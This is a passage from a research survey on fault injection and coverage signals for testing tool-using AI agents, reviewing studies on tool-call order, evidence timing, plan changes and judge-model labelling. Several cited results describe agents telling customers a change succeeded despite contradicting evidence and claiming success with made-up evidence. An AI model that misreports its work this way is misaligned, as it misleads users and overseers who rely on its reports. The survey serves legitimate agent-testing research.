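The number of tool calls didn't change significantly in any scaffold. Iannillo and colleagues conclude that faults instead change which tool the agent calls next. The agent used a different tool after 57% of faulted calls, used the same tool again after 21%, and made no more calls after 22%.

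These figures don't establish that faults change the order of tool calls, because agents often switch tools without a fault. In its baseline run, the refund agent switches tools after every call except the last. Showing an effect would require the same percentages for fault-free runs, which the paper doesn't give.

The evidence is better for a difference between loud faults, which return explicit errors, and silent faults, which return wrong output. Runs with silent faults averaged 7.5 fired faults and runs with loud faults averaged 4.2, a gap that appeared in all three scaffolds. A permanent fault fires on every call, so these counts roughly equal the number of calls. Agents seem to stop sooner after an error message than after silently wrong output, which gives them no such reason to stop. A tool-call signal could detect the earlier stop as a shorter sequence.

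Iannillo and colleagues didn't compare environment states. The final answer was informative on average but unreliable in single runs. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory without calling any tool, and the judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

### One wrong argument

The third experiment changes what the agent sends to a tool instead of what the tool returns. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) intercepts the agent's first tool call and replaces one argument with a valid but wrong value. For example, the agent asks for the weather in London and receives the weather in Manchester.

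The tools are simulated, so a program can work out the correct result for each task. It separately checks whether the agent called the required tools in a permitted order, whether the arguments were right, whether the resulting state was right, and whether the correct tool results support the agent's answer.

Across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% in clean runs to 74.5% in faulted runs. The clean error rate was high partly because the scaffold didn't show the models how to format tool-call arguments. Only the faulted run was wrong in 286 pairs, and only the clean run was wrong in 47. The fault probably helped in few of those 47, so they give a rough idea of the noise. The net effect is (286 − 47) ÷ 1,085, or 22.0 percentage points. The increase was 44.7 points among the 376 pairs in which the faulted run executed at least one call and no call was malformed.

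Gurram's program records the first check that each run failed. In 157 of the 286 pairs, the faulted run made all the required calls in a permitted order but never repeated the corrupted call with the right argument. A signal based only on tool names would probably have missed most of these. In another 48 pairs, the faulted run left out a required call, which such a signal could detect.

Including arguments helps only if the logger records them before the injector changes them. In 152 of the 157 runs, the model wrote correct arguments and the injector then changed one. A logger that recorded calls after this change would count nearly every injected fault as new, even if the agent behaved as before. A search should log what the model wrote and record the injected change separately.

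Environment state would reveal the fault when the corrupted call writes something, such as an appointment on the wrong date, but not when it only reads data, such as the weather in Manchester. The program stops at the first failed check, so its categories don't show how many of the 157 runs also left a wrong record.

In 135 of the 157 runs, the final answer contained values that the correct tool results didn't support. The checker again needs those results to detect this. Three judge models given only a short description of the task estimated the fault's effect at 2.5 points instead of 22.0.

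Tool names are a good signal when the failure consists of skipping a tool. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents that check claims against the datasheets of electronic components. Rules based on which tools a run had used detected all 53 completed silent failures on two models. The experimenters had created these failures by withholding the tools, so the result isn't surprising. The same rules can't detect when an agent uses the right tools on the wrong document.

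### Whether the agent saw evidence against the fault

*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, notes that a wrong answer can have several causes: the agent may have accepted the first result it saw, checked it against more bad data, or found the correct data and still drawn the wrong conclusion. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) measure this problem in *SSCBench*.

The main example is an airline agent that changes a reservation. The tool reports success but doesn't save the change. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed, then looks up the reservation and finds the old flight. In another, it looks up the reservation first, finds the old flight, and still tells the customer that the flight has changed. The fault and the false statement are the same in both runs, but only in the second does the agent ignore evidence it already has.

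He and colleagues define four moments in a faulted run:

- *T*F: the false information reaches the agent.
- *T*E: the agent has seen enough evidence to contradict it. If this never happens, *T*E is infinite.
- *T*S: the agent first says or does something that depends on the affected fact, whether rightly or wrongly.
- *T*U: the agent first treats the false information as true.

The evidence came before use if *T*E < *T*S, after use if *T*S < *T*E < ∞, and never if *T*E = ∞. A record counts as evidence only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the false information, concerns the same item and the same request, and is unaffected by the fault. Together with what the agent already knows, it must also be enough to contradict the false claim.

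SSCBench has 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults. It includes a case only if the agent could have found the evidence in time through its normal tools. Five models produced 1,191 faulted runs, and the main analysis of the unsaved reservation covers 141 of those runs.

| Evidence that the change wasn't saved | Runs | Runs that relied on the false success |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | 57 | 17 |
| After use | 27 | 27 |
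| Never | 57 | 57 |

Of the 141 runs, 101 relied on the false success. This shows that the fault spreads, but only 17 runs support the stronger claim that the agent ignored evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did not see it in any of its 30.

The final message can also be misleading. Of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late, 26 had stopped endorsing the false claim by the end, so an oracle that reads only the last message could pass a run in which the agent had already misinformed the customer. Of the 17 that saw the evidence in time but relied on the false success anyway, 14 still endorsed it at the end.

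For the unsaved change, the order of tool calls can show whether the agent looked up the reservation, because the lookup is a tool call. Unless a later attempt succeeds, the change is missing from the final database either way, so the database can't distinguish these runs.

### A possible signal with three values

The measurement by He and colleagues could be used as a coverage signal, though they don't propose one. A search could label each faulted run by whether the agent saw contradicting evidence before using the false information, after using it, or never. A run would count as new if its label hadn't yet appeared for that fact. None of these studies tried this in a search.

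The signal has few possible values, which limits false novelty. It is also fairly stable. When He and colleagues repeated 89 combinations of case and model, the label changed in 11. The signal separates the runs in the table above well. In the first group, 17 of 57 runs relied on the false success, compared with all 84 runs in the other two groups combined. But much of this difference is built into the definition, because an agent that hasn't yet seen evidence against a claim has little reason to doubt it.

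A related experiment gives somewhat stronger support. He et al. removed a cue that encouraged agents to look up the reservation again after changing it. The number of runs in which the agent saw the evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and the number in which it relied on the false success rose from 76 to all 115.

For simple faults, the new signal may provide no information beyond the order of tool calls. Suppose `issue_refund` reports success but pays nothing. The refund agent might look up the order again before emailing the customer, after emailing, or not at all. Consecutive pairs of tool calls already distinguish these three runs.

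The signal would be more useful when the same call can be evidence of a fault in one run but not in another. In one SSCBench fault, the tool returns the wrong option for an item the customer ordered. The agent can use the product record to catch this error only once it knows which version of the product the customer bought. Tool names alone don't show whether the agent knows this.

In other cases the label never changes. Two of the four faults deliver the contradicting evidence in the same response as the false information, so agents in all 299 of their runs in the main analysis had the evidence before they could use the false information. Agents still relied on the false information in all 149 runs with a wrong return date and in 89 of 150 with a wrong payment type, so having the evidence in the trajectory doesn't show that the agent noticed it.

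Extraction also requires someone to specify which records would contradict each fault. With such specifications, the automatic labels of He and colleagues matched those of human reviewers in 66 of 70 cases. The signal doesn't apply to faults that involve no false claim, such as a genuine permission error.

### Checking that the fault arrived

Before using any signature, a search should check whether the agent encountered the fault. In the tool-server experiment, 55 of the 450 runs assigned a fault received none. In 29 of these the agent made no tool calls, and in the other 26 the injector drew an occasional fault that never fired. The 55 runs scored 6.93 on average, against 2.72 for runs with at least one fault.

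A fault can fail to have an effect at four points:

1. **The injector never acts.** In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, faults that removed a tool or changed its format fired in only 71% and 74% of trials, even though the team chose tools from the task's reference solution.
2. **The injector acts but changes nothing.** In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, the partial-data fault fired in 307 runs, but in 84 of them the tool's output contained nothing it could cut or alter.
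3. **The scaffold hides the change.** Khurdi audited 76 places where a test system handled errors and found none that showed the agent a tool error as an error. The agent received a normal result or an empty object, so a loud fault could reach it as a silent one.
4. **The agent never uses the affected data.** This happened in 5 of the 96 wrong-option runs in the main analysis of SSCBench.

Without these checks, an agent that avoids its tools looks robust. In Gurram's experiment, the faults had almost no effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash because it executed no tool in 165 of its 175 faulted runs. In ChaosLLM, every agent that answered correctly despite a hanging tool had never called that tool.

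A run whose fault never fired is still useful. Any new signature in that run arose without a fault, so the search can add it to its list of known noise. The search shouldn't add the fault to the corpus, but it can move the fault to a tool that the agent does call.

### What state snapshots catch and cost

State snapshots are most informative when a fault changes only what the agent reads and the agent then writes to the environment. The injector in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* corrupts a result without changing the environment, so any later difference in state comes from the agent's actions or from noise. The $80 refund after the shortened policy is one such difference.

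When the fault itself changes the state, a snapshot may detect the fault but not the agent's reaction. The unsaved reservation leaves the database different from the baseline even if the agent notices the problem and reports it. He et al. saw a similar effect with a detector based on rules that normal database contents satisfy. It raised no alarms in 40 clean runs, but raised alarms in 29 of 32 faulted runs in which the agent had not relied on the false information. A search guided by such a detector would keep almost every fault that fired.

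Copying a few database tables takes a fraction of a second, as Khurdi's measurements showed. Capturing a whole sandbox takes longer. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring agents, has to save both the running processes and the file system. *DeltaBox* (2026) gives times for three existing methods:

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1.07 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
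| CubeSandbox | 0.84 seconds | 0.64 seconds |
| Copy files and replay earlier actions | Not given | 14.2 seconds |

With E2B, taking a snapshot after each step of a 40-step run would add about 43 seconds. Taking snapshots only after writes would add less time. If a full snapshot also restores the conversation, the search can return to the moment just before a fault and try several variants from there, without repeating the earlier steps or adding their sampling noise. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) notes that snapshots don't cover external services or lasting effects such as sent emails.

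None of these experiments used a signal to choose the next fault. The teams chose their faults, or the rules for drawing them, in advance, and they mostly measured signals in runs that had already failed. A guided search needs a signal that changes before the fault is severe enough to cause a failure. In the revenue example, a first variant might drop only rows with no sales, so the total stays correct. If no signal distinguishes that run from the baseline, the search has no basis for keeping the fault and trying the variant that drops half the revenue.

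## Collected trajectories: plan changes and other behaviour inside a run

An agent that abandons its first approach after a fault has reacted to the fault, even if it still finishes the task. A plan change could therefore mark a fault as promising before any run fails. The evidence on plan changes comes mostly from large collections of recorded runs, most of which had no injected fault. Researchers have searched these collections for behaviour that separates successful runs from failed ones.

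### Extracting a plan change

Explicit to-do lists are the easiest plans to track. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) prints the instructions for the planning tool `update_plan`. On any task of about three steps or more, the agent must call this tool before doing anything else. It must keep exactly one item in progress and resend the complete list with every update. Because the model rewrites the list each time, it may reword an item by accident, so a program that tracks plan changes has to compare types of step instead of exact wording.

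A list also records only what the agent intends to do. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then work through the task one action at a time. A rule-based program matched the planned steps to the agent's actions and counted a plan as kept if every step it could check happened in the planned order, even with other actions in between. The models kept 12–45% of their plans on three of the four benchmarks (the abstract gives 22–45%, which leaves out the lowest result) and 42–68% on the fourth, a set of web-browsing tasks.

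On another set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps. Part of this drop comes from the rule that one missed step breaks a plan, since longer plans have more steps to miss. Exact matching of tool sequences is strict in the same way.

A plan-edit signal therefore counts an edit as new even if the agent never acts on it, and misses any step the agent drops without updating the list. The search could require a matching action, so that "try the refund again" counts only if another `issue_refund` follows. But a repeated refund call already produces a new pair of tool calls, so the plan edit would add little.

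Another method looks for switches in the type of action, without using the stated plan. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) reduces a coding agent's run to phases such as locating the bug, patching it and validating the patch, then flags shortcuts and backtracks. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) divide runs into navigation, reproduction of the bug, patching and validation. Their rules depend on context, so running a newly written test counts as reproduction before the first code edit and as validation after it. Two people labelled 320 actions without seeing the program's labels, and the agreement among all three was 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

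Four phases allow only 4 × 3 = 12 different switches, so this signal saturates quickly. The order in which the phases first appear is a slightly finer signal, with 64 possible values for runs that contain at least one phase. It also ignores later returns to a phase, so a long run can't keep producing new items.

A record of phases doesn't show when an agent changes its mind within a phase. A coding agent that drops one explanation of a bug for another may go on editing code. The refund agent's phases might be looking things up, paying and reporting. Fault A adds a second payment within the paying phase, and fault B changes only the amount, so neither causes a switch between phases. A switch can also occur without a change of mind. Returning to patching after a test is often ordinary debugging, and Liu and colleagues count such a run as following the plan.

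The rules also depend on the log format. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) needed 45 parsers to sort 184 action patterns from many coding agents into common types, but a tester with a single agent needs far fewer.

For agents that edit files, a program can measure lost progress directly. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) defines a distance *D* that starts at 1, when the agent has made no edits, and reaches 0 when the files reproduce a known correct repair. Backtracking at time *t* is:

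*D*(*t*) − (the smallest value of *D* up to time *t*)

If an agent's distance from a correct repair falls to 0.3, then returns to 0.7 when the agent undoes an edit, the agent has backtracked by 0.4. This measure requires a correct repair for comparison, and it can't detect a change of plan before the first edit.

The remaining method is to have a model read the agent's reasoning. The prompt in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) instructs a judge model to look for a section labelled as the plan and any later replans, and to report when it can't find a plan. Without such labels, the judge has to interpret free text, where apparent changes of direction are usually minor. In *ReasonOps* (2026), a judge model classified 1,294 moments at which a model backtracked while answering difficult science questions. The model was rechecking a single calculation or fact in 85.4% of them and abandoned its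 strategy in only 1.6%. Agents whose tools have failed may change strategy more often, but a signal that counted every "wait, let me check" as a plan change would mostly record double-checking.

### From noticing a change to revising the strategy

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens before an agent changes its strategy. Its system, AGNI, starts with a task that a model has already solved by typing commands in a terminal. AGNI finds an assumption behind the solution and changes the environment to make that assumption false. For example, if the solution writes to a particular folder, AGNI might make the folder read-only. The instructions and tests stay the same, and the agent has to discover the change itself.

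AGNI keeps a changed environment only if the original solution now fails, a revised solution works, and GPT-5.5 solves the task at least once. A fault search could use this filter to avoid faults that make a task impossible.

Seven models attempted each task five times with the change and five times without it. With the change, average success fell from 84% to 53% on one set of tasks, from 64% to 38% on another, and from 56% to 40% on a third. On the first set, telling the agents about the change in advance recovered 72% of the loss on average, which means that much of the difficulty was in working out what had changed.

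Singh and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 label each turn of the changed runs in the first set. The labels mark whether the agent had interacted with the changed component, observed the change, recognised it, diagnosed it or revised its strategy.

| Share of runs in which the agent… | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
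| Solved the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The two models detected the change equally often, but Grok-4.20 was much less likely to identify the cause and respond. The weaker models also retried failed approaches more often.

The comparison favours GPT-5.5, which built the environments, had to be able to solve them, and judged the runs. AGNI also discarded an environment if GPT-5.5 ever solved it without adapting, so part of the link between revision and success comes from how the environments were selected. The steep decline within Grok-4.20's own runs is harder to explain this way.

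These stages could serve as coverage items, although Singh and colleagues didn't use them to choose tests. Under fault B, the refund agent interacts with the fault by calling `get_policy` and observes it when the returned text ends too soon. It might then recognise that the policy looks incomplete, diagnose that the tool cut it off, and revise its strategy by asking a colleague for the full text.

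If every stage is a separate item, a run that reaches revision covers all five at once. A later run in which the agent notices the missing text and pays the $80 anyway then adds no new items, even though it is the run the tester wants. Recording only the furthest stage reached for each tool avoids this. Each tool then has six possible values, including "none", so the refund agent's four tools have 24 in total.

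Because the search injects a known fault, it can specify what the judge should look for. Using a judge still adds to the cost of every run, and the judge's labels may be wrong.

### Evidence that agents didn't use

Agents often fail even when the trajectory already contains the information they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The runs came from two public collections, mostly of question-answering tasks. Claude read each run in full and recorded where the error entered, whether anything contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

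- In 68 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure.
- In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. Agents never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on.
- In 29 of the 95 runs (31%), an agent, tool or verifier flagged that something was wrong.
- In 34 runs some response followed, usually a retry or a new plan. No response fully removed the false belief or other faulty state, and four removed part of it.

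Typically, a new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so the agent repeated the same loop in a different form. A signal based on plan edits could count each of these replans as a discovery. Tracking whether the agent has dropped the false belief would be more useful, but much harder.

The finding that no response removed the faulty state largely reflects how Wang and colleagues selected errors. For each run, they recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, so an error that the agents had fully repaired was unlikely to be recorded. In 11 runs, the recorded error came later than the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. In most of these, the agents had fixed the earlier error and then failed because of another one.

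The sample also contains no successful runs, so it can't show whether unused evidence is more common in failed runs. An agent might ignore a contradictory search result and still reach the right answer.

A text search of one whole collection found a failure unrelated to plans. In 26 of 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter blocked the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A scaffold-branch signal could pick out such a run if the fallback had its own branch, but a plan signal would probably miss it.

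### How command-line runs fail

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, included successes as well. Their study, published in July, covers 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on terminal tasks, produced by seven models in three scaffolds. Claude drafted the labels, and two people reviewed them and made the final decisions. In each failed run they marked three moments:

- **Decisive error:** the mistake that determined the failure, at a median of step 7.
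- **Lock-in:** the point after which the agent never recovered, at around step 12.
- **First visible sign:** the first observable evidence of the failure, at around step 16.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In one run, an agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2, but the command failed without an error message. The agent then built a website in the wrong folder and got its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the project. Its commands in between may have looked much like those of a successful run, so a signal based on command names could easily have missed the problem.

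Successful and failed runs contained visible error signals about equally often, in 74% and 72% of cases. But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. This is some of the best evidence for a coverage item based on whether the agent reacts to an error. But part of the gap comes from the method. Zhao and colleagues counted only responses before lock-in, which gave agents in failed runs about 12 steps to respond. Successful runs have no lock-in, so their agents could respond at any point.

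Much of what happens in a failed run comes after lock-in.

| What the agent mostly did after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

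An agent repairing the wrong problem may try many different fixes, each with new tool calls and perhaps a new entry in its plan. A search would count these as new behaviour, but they come too late to give early warning of the failure. An equally serious fault that makes the agent give up after two steps produces far less new behaviour.

### Why longer runs look like failures

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared three coding agents on two sets of software bugs and found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. Long runs may therefore be a sign of trouble, but the study didn't account for the difficulty of the tasks.

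Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs in which 19 agents each attempted nearly all of the same 500 tasks. Across tasks, each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. Comparing different agents on the same task reversed the result. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 263 of these tasks (63%).

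A small invented example shows how both results can be true.

| Task | Careful agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Succeeds in 30 steps | Succeeds in 20 steps |
| Medium | Succeeds in 40 steps | Fails in 30 steps |
| Hard | Fails in 60 steps | Fails in 50 steps |

The careful agent's successes average 35 steps and its one failure takes 60. The hasty agent's one success takes 20 steps and its failures average 40. Each agent's failures are longer than its successes because harder tasks take more steps and agents fail at them more often. But on the medium task, the only one where the agents' outcomes differ, the careful agent succeeds because it does more work.

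Neither comparison matches a fault search, which normally keeps both the agent and the task fixed. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run of each agent on each task, so they couldn't compare runs of the same agent on the same task.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate task difficulty from run-level failure. They measured predictions with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In their example, an agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.5 within each task, because it uses no information from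 the individual run.

Predictors that used data from the run itself performed little better early on. In one collection of SWE-agent runs, a predictor using the first five turns scored 0.69 across tasks but 0.54 within them. The within-task score rose to 0.65 after 20 turns. In a collection of 67,074 runs of another coding agent, the within-task score stayed at about 0.5 throughout the first 20 turns.

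Unusual behaviour is also a weak sign of failure. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) studied 22 models that each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. It defined the usual tools for each task as those that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by the model's own family. Successful runs overlapped more with the usual tools than failed runs of the same model on the same task, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was undetectable in the first half of the run, and measures that included the order of calls gave weaker results.

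Lee argues that drifting away from the usual tools causes failure, but acknowledges that an unobserved factor could cause both and that an experiment is needed. For example, an agent already in trouble might try unusual tools. He also found that agents retried the same tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run succeeded. A retry may be a new coverage item, but in these runs retrying had little relation to the outcome.

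These results are a problem for any signal that rewards long or unusual runs. Longer runs have more chances to produce something new, so a search across many tasks could fill its corpus with faults on hard tasks, where the agent takes many steps and often fails anyway. On a single task, extra steps may indicate recovery. In the AGNI experiments, the models that adapted best took 1.4 to 2.2 extra turns on average after a change, while the weakest took less than one extra turn. A search should therefore compare each run with baseline runs of the same task, and prefer items whose number doesn't grow with run length, such as the furthest stage of adaptation.

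### What recorded runs can't test

A signal that separates failed runs from successful ones may still guide a search poorly. To guide it well, the signal must lead the search to keep faults whose variants expose new failures more often than variants of other faults. Recorded collections don't contain those variants, because nobody used the signal to decide what to run next.

Suppose agents that revise their plans fail twice as often as those that don't. A search that kept every fault followed by a revision might find the same failure repeatedly.

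Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study by Vasudev and colleagues in which a model predicted failures well on recorded runs but could lower the success rate when it intervened in live ones, because it disrupted runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The stages of adaptation and the response to error messages are reasonable candidates for a coverage signal. Testing whether they help would require comparing a search guided by them with an otherwise identical search that doesn't use them, and counting the distinct failures each one finds.

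## Annotation studies: behaviour categories assigned by a judge model

The stages of adaptation in the AGNI experiments came from a judge model that read each run and labelled it. A judge can label almost any behaviour, including some that leaves no trace in the tool calls, such as an agent reporting a success that never happened. To guide a search, the same behaviour must also get the same label every time, which depends partly on the judge and partly on where the list of categories comes from.

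### Fixed and discovered lists

A tester can write the list of behaviour categories in advance and apply it to every run. If each category counts as one item, a search with 14 categories can keep at most 14 runs as new, because each run has to add at least one unseen category. Counting every combination of categories as an item would remove this limit in practice, since 14 categories have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations.

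The alternative is to have a model propose categories from the runs. Such a list can include behaviour nobody anticipated, but it can also grow because the model describes the same behaviour in different words. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, give the history of one category, "edit application errors", from runs of SWE-agent. Their system later proposed "misapplied edits", "fragile edit outcomes", "syntax-breaking edits" and several others. A managing model merged ten of these proposals, under nine different names, into the original category, so a search that compared names would have counted nine more discoveries.

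A list with several levels can limit this growth. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, divide behaviour into 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. They expect the finest level to keep growing while the upper two stay fairly stable. Applying the list to held-out descriptions, they found no new actions, and the new sub-actions were minor variations of existing ones. A search could count only the upper two levels as coverage items and use the finest level to explain runs to people.

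The best-known fixed list is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six expert annotators helped build it from seven multi-agent systems and more than 200 tasks. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies MAST only to failed runs and notes that several modes require agents to communicate with each other. A search on a single agent could never reach those modes. MAST also can't guide a search to its first failure, because it only categorises failures.

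### Agreement beyond chance

Studies of judges often report how often the judge and a person chose the same label. For a rare category, that figure can be high even if the judge never uses the label. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance can greatly lower an agreement score. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a judge model and a rule-based program each decided whether an agent's tool results supported its answer, and they agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. The judge accepted 6.4% of the answers and the program 20.9%, so they would have agreed on 0.064 × 0.209 + 0.936 × 0.791 = 75.4% by chance. The κ, which corrects for this, is 0.09.

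Agreement also depends on what the coders have to label. Two of Gao and colleagues' coders reached a κ of 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions, and a model's agreement with the main coder was close behind, at 0.74 and 0.71. They were labelling 20 sentences from research papers, which describe behaviour more tidily than a trajectory does. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compares one person's labels with those of GPT-OSS-120B on 56 steps from eight real trajectories, using similar broad categories. κ was 0.43 for retrieval, 0.22 for planning, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.11 for grounding, which covers exchanges with users, tools and the environment. The sample is small, but these are poor results for categories this broad.

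### Skill Coverage

A judge has an easier job if each category is a precise question about the run. Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, get such questions from skills, which are documents of reusable instructions for agents. They turn each testable instruction into a constraint of the form:

When (applicability condition), the agent shall (expected behaviour).

For example, one constraint requires the agent to use Excel formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet. If the agent never adds calculated values, the run doesn't cover the constraint. If it adds them with formulas, the label is Pass, and if it calculates them in Python and pastes in the results, the label is Fail. Pass and Fail both count as covered because the run tested the constraint.

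A model proposed the constraints, and people then removed, merged, split and repaired them. The result was 4,283 constraints from 202 skills, attached to the 87 tasks of the SkillsBench benchmark. Since some tasks share skills, one pass through the benchmark requires 5,298 judgments. For each judgment, the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, receives one constraint and the whole trajectory.

Before using the judge at scale, Tan and colleagues had two people label 359 constraint-trajectory pairs and compared the judge's labels with theirs.

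| Comparison | Covered or not covered | Not covered, Pass or Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 98.05% (κ = 0.961) | 95.54% (κ = 0.924) |
| Judge and people | 88.58% (κ = 0.770) | 81.89% (κ = 0.695) |

These are good figures for labels on whole trajectories. All 359 trajectories came from one configuration, the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5, so agreement on the other four configurations is unknown. Tan and colleagues then froze the judge's prompt, the evidence format and the labels, and ran the whole benchmark three times per configuration.

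| Model and agent | Constraints covered | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenHands | 45.51% | 40.23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenHands | 43.73% | 32.95% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 43.60% | 53.26% |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 41.64% | 37.55% |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 38.66% | 52.87% |

More than half of the instructions went untested in every configuration. In every configuration, successful runs covered more constraints than failed ones (50–61% versus 42–48%), by an average of 10 percentage points. Claude Code's overall coverage of 38.66% is below both ranges, so the two analyses must have counted constraints differently.

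Tan and colleagues also rewrote skills to emphasise instructions that agents had broken in failed tasks, without adding new information. When they reran the failed tasks, an average of 16.0% succeeded, ranging from 7.0% for the weakest configuration to 30.7% for Codex. Some of these successes are probably luck, because agents sometimes pass a task on a second attempt anyway, and the paper reports no comparison with reruns that used the original skills.

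The same form of constraint would suit a fault search. For the refund agent, one might be "when a refund call times out, the agent shall check the order before trying again". The baseline run doesn't cover this constraint, but any timeout on `issue_refund` would, including the harmless one that comes before the write, so the search would keep that run as a starting point for fault A. Another might be "when an order contains a clearance item, the agent shall leave it out of the refund". The baseline run already covers it with a Pass. Fault B changes the label to Fail, which is new only if the search counts Pass and Fail as separate items. Because the constraint comes from the full policy, the judge can catch fault B even though the agent saw a shortened version of the policy.

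### Categories discovered from the runs

Lu and colleagues' system, AutoTraceGT, automates grounded theory, a method from the social sciences for building categories out of the data instead of starting with a hypothesis. It works in rounds of 30 trajectories:

1. A model reads each trajectory and gives each episode a label of two to five words, with the step numbers and a verbatim quote.
2. Another model groups the round's labels into categories.
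3. A managing model adds each category to the running list or merges it with an existing one.
4. The process stops when additions stay below a threshold for two consecutive rounds.

To test whether the list is reproducible, Lu and colleagues ran the system three times for each of 12 combinations of dataset and model, using different trajectories each time. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which measures how closely their overall meanings match. Lists from the same combination had a median similarity of 0.929, compared with 0.791 for lists from different combinations.

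That difference is clear, but the measure is not sensitive enough for a coverage signal. In one test, Lu and colleagues weakened the instruction to merge similar categories. The list for SWE-agent grew from 20 categories to 26, but its similarity to the original was still 0.957. A search using the longer list would have had six more categories to discover.

Lists that different models built from the same dataset also overlapped more than chance would explain (*p* < 0.001 for every dataset), though they weren't necessarily interchangeable. The four models in the main test all came from OpenAI. When Lu and colleagues tried Gemini 3 Flash on the SWE-agent runs, it typically stopped at 11 categories.

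AutoTraceGT's lists of categories agreed fairly well with human analysis. Experts had already sorted the failures in three other datasets into types and noted the cause of each one. GPT-5 judged whether AutoTraceGT's categories covered them.

| Dataset | Human failure types covered | Human notes covered |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 75.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 73.7% | 58.0% |
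| WebShop (online shopping) | 90.9% | 87.9% |

Seventeen of the system's categories had no human counterpart. Two people reviewed them, accepted all 17 as real behaviour, and agreed that 14 were related to failure. In one category, the agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before. A signal based on plan edits can't distinguish this from a real change of plan.

A practical compromise is to discover the categories from a sample of runs, have a person review them, and freeze the list before the search starts. Building a full list with GPT-5-mini cost between $0.74 and $1.91, so the human review would probably cost more.

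### People's verdicts on judges' critiques

Counting matching labels doesn't measure whether the judge had a good reason for its label. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had judge models check each step of customer-service and data-science runs and explain every error they flagged. Three experienced data scientists then reviewed the flags. On trajectories that all three had labelled, their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

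| Judge | Right step, good explanation | Right step, poor explanation | No error there |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 250 | 112 | 68 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 157 | 109 | 187 |
| Qwen3-235B | 148 | 68 | 32 |
| Total | 555 | 289 | 287 |

Only 49% of the 1,131 flags were fully right. Pisupati and colleagues report that the strongest judge was right about the step around 88% of the time and about the reason 65% of the time. In the pooled counts, the highest figures are slightly lower, at 87% and 60%, both for Qwen3. Wrong reasons matter for coverage because a judge that finds a real error but gives the wrong reason for it may well assign the wrong category.

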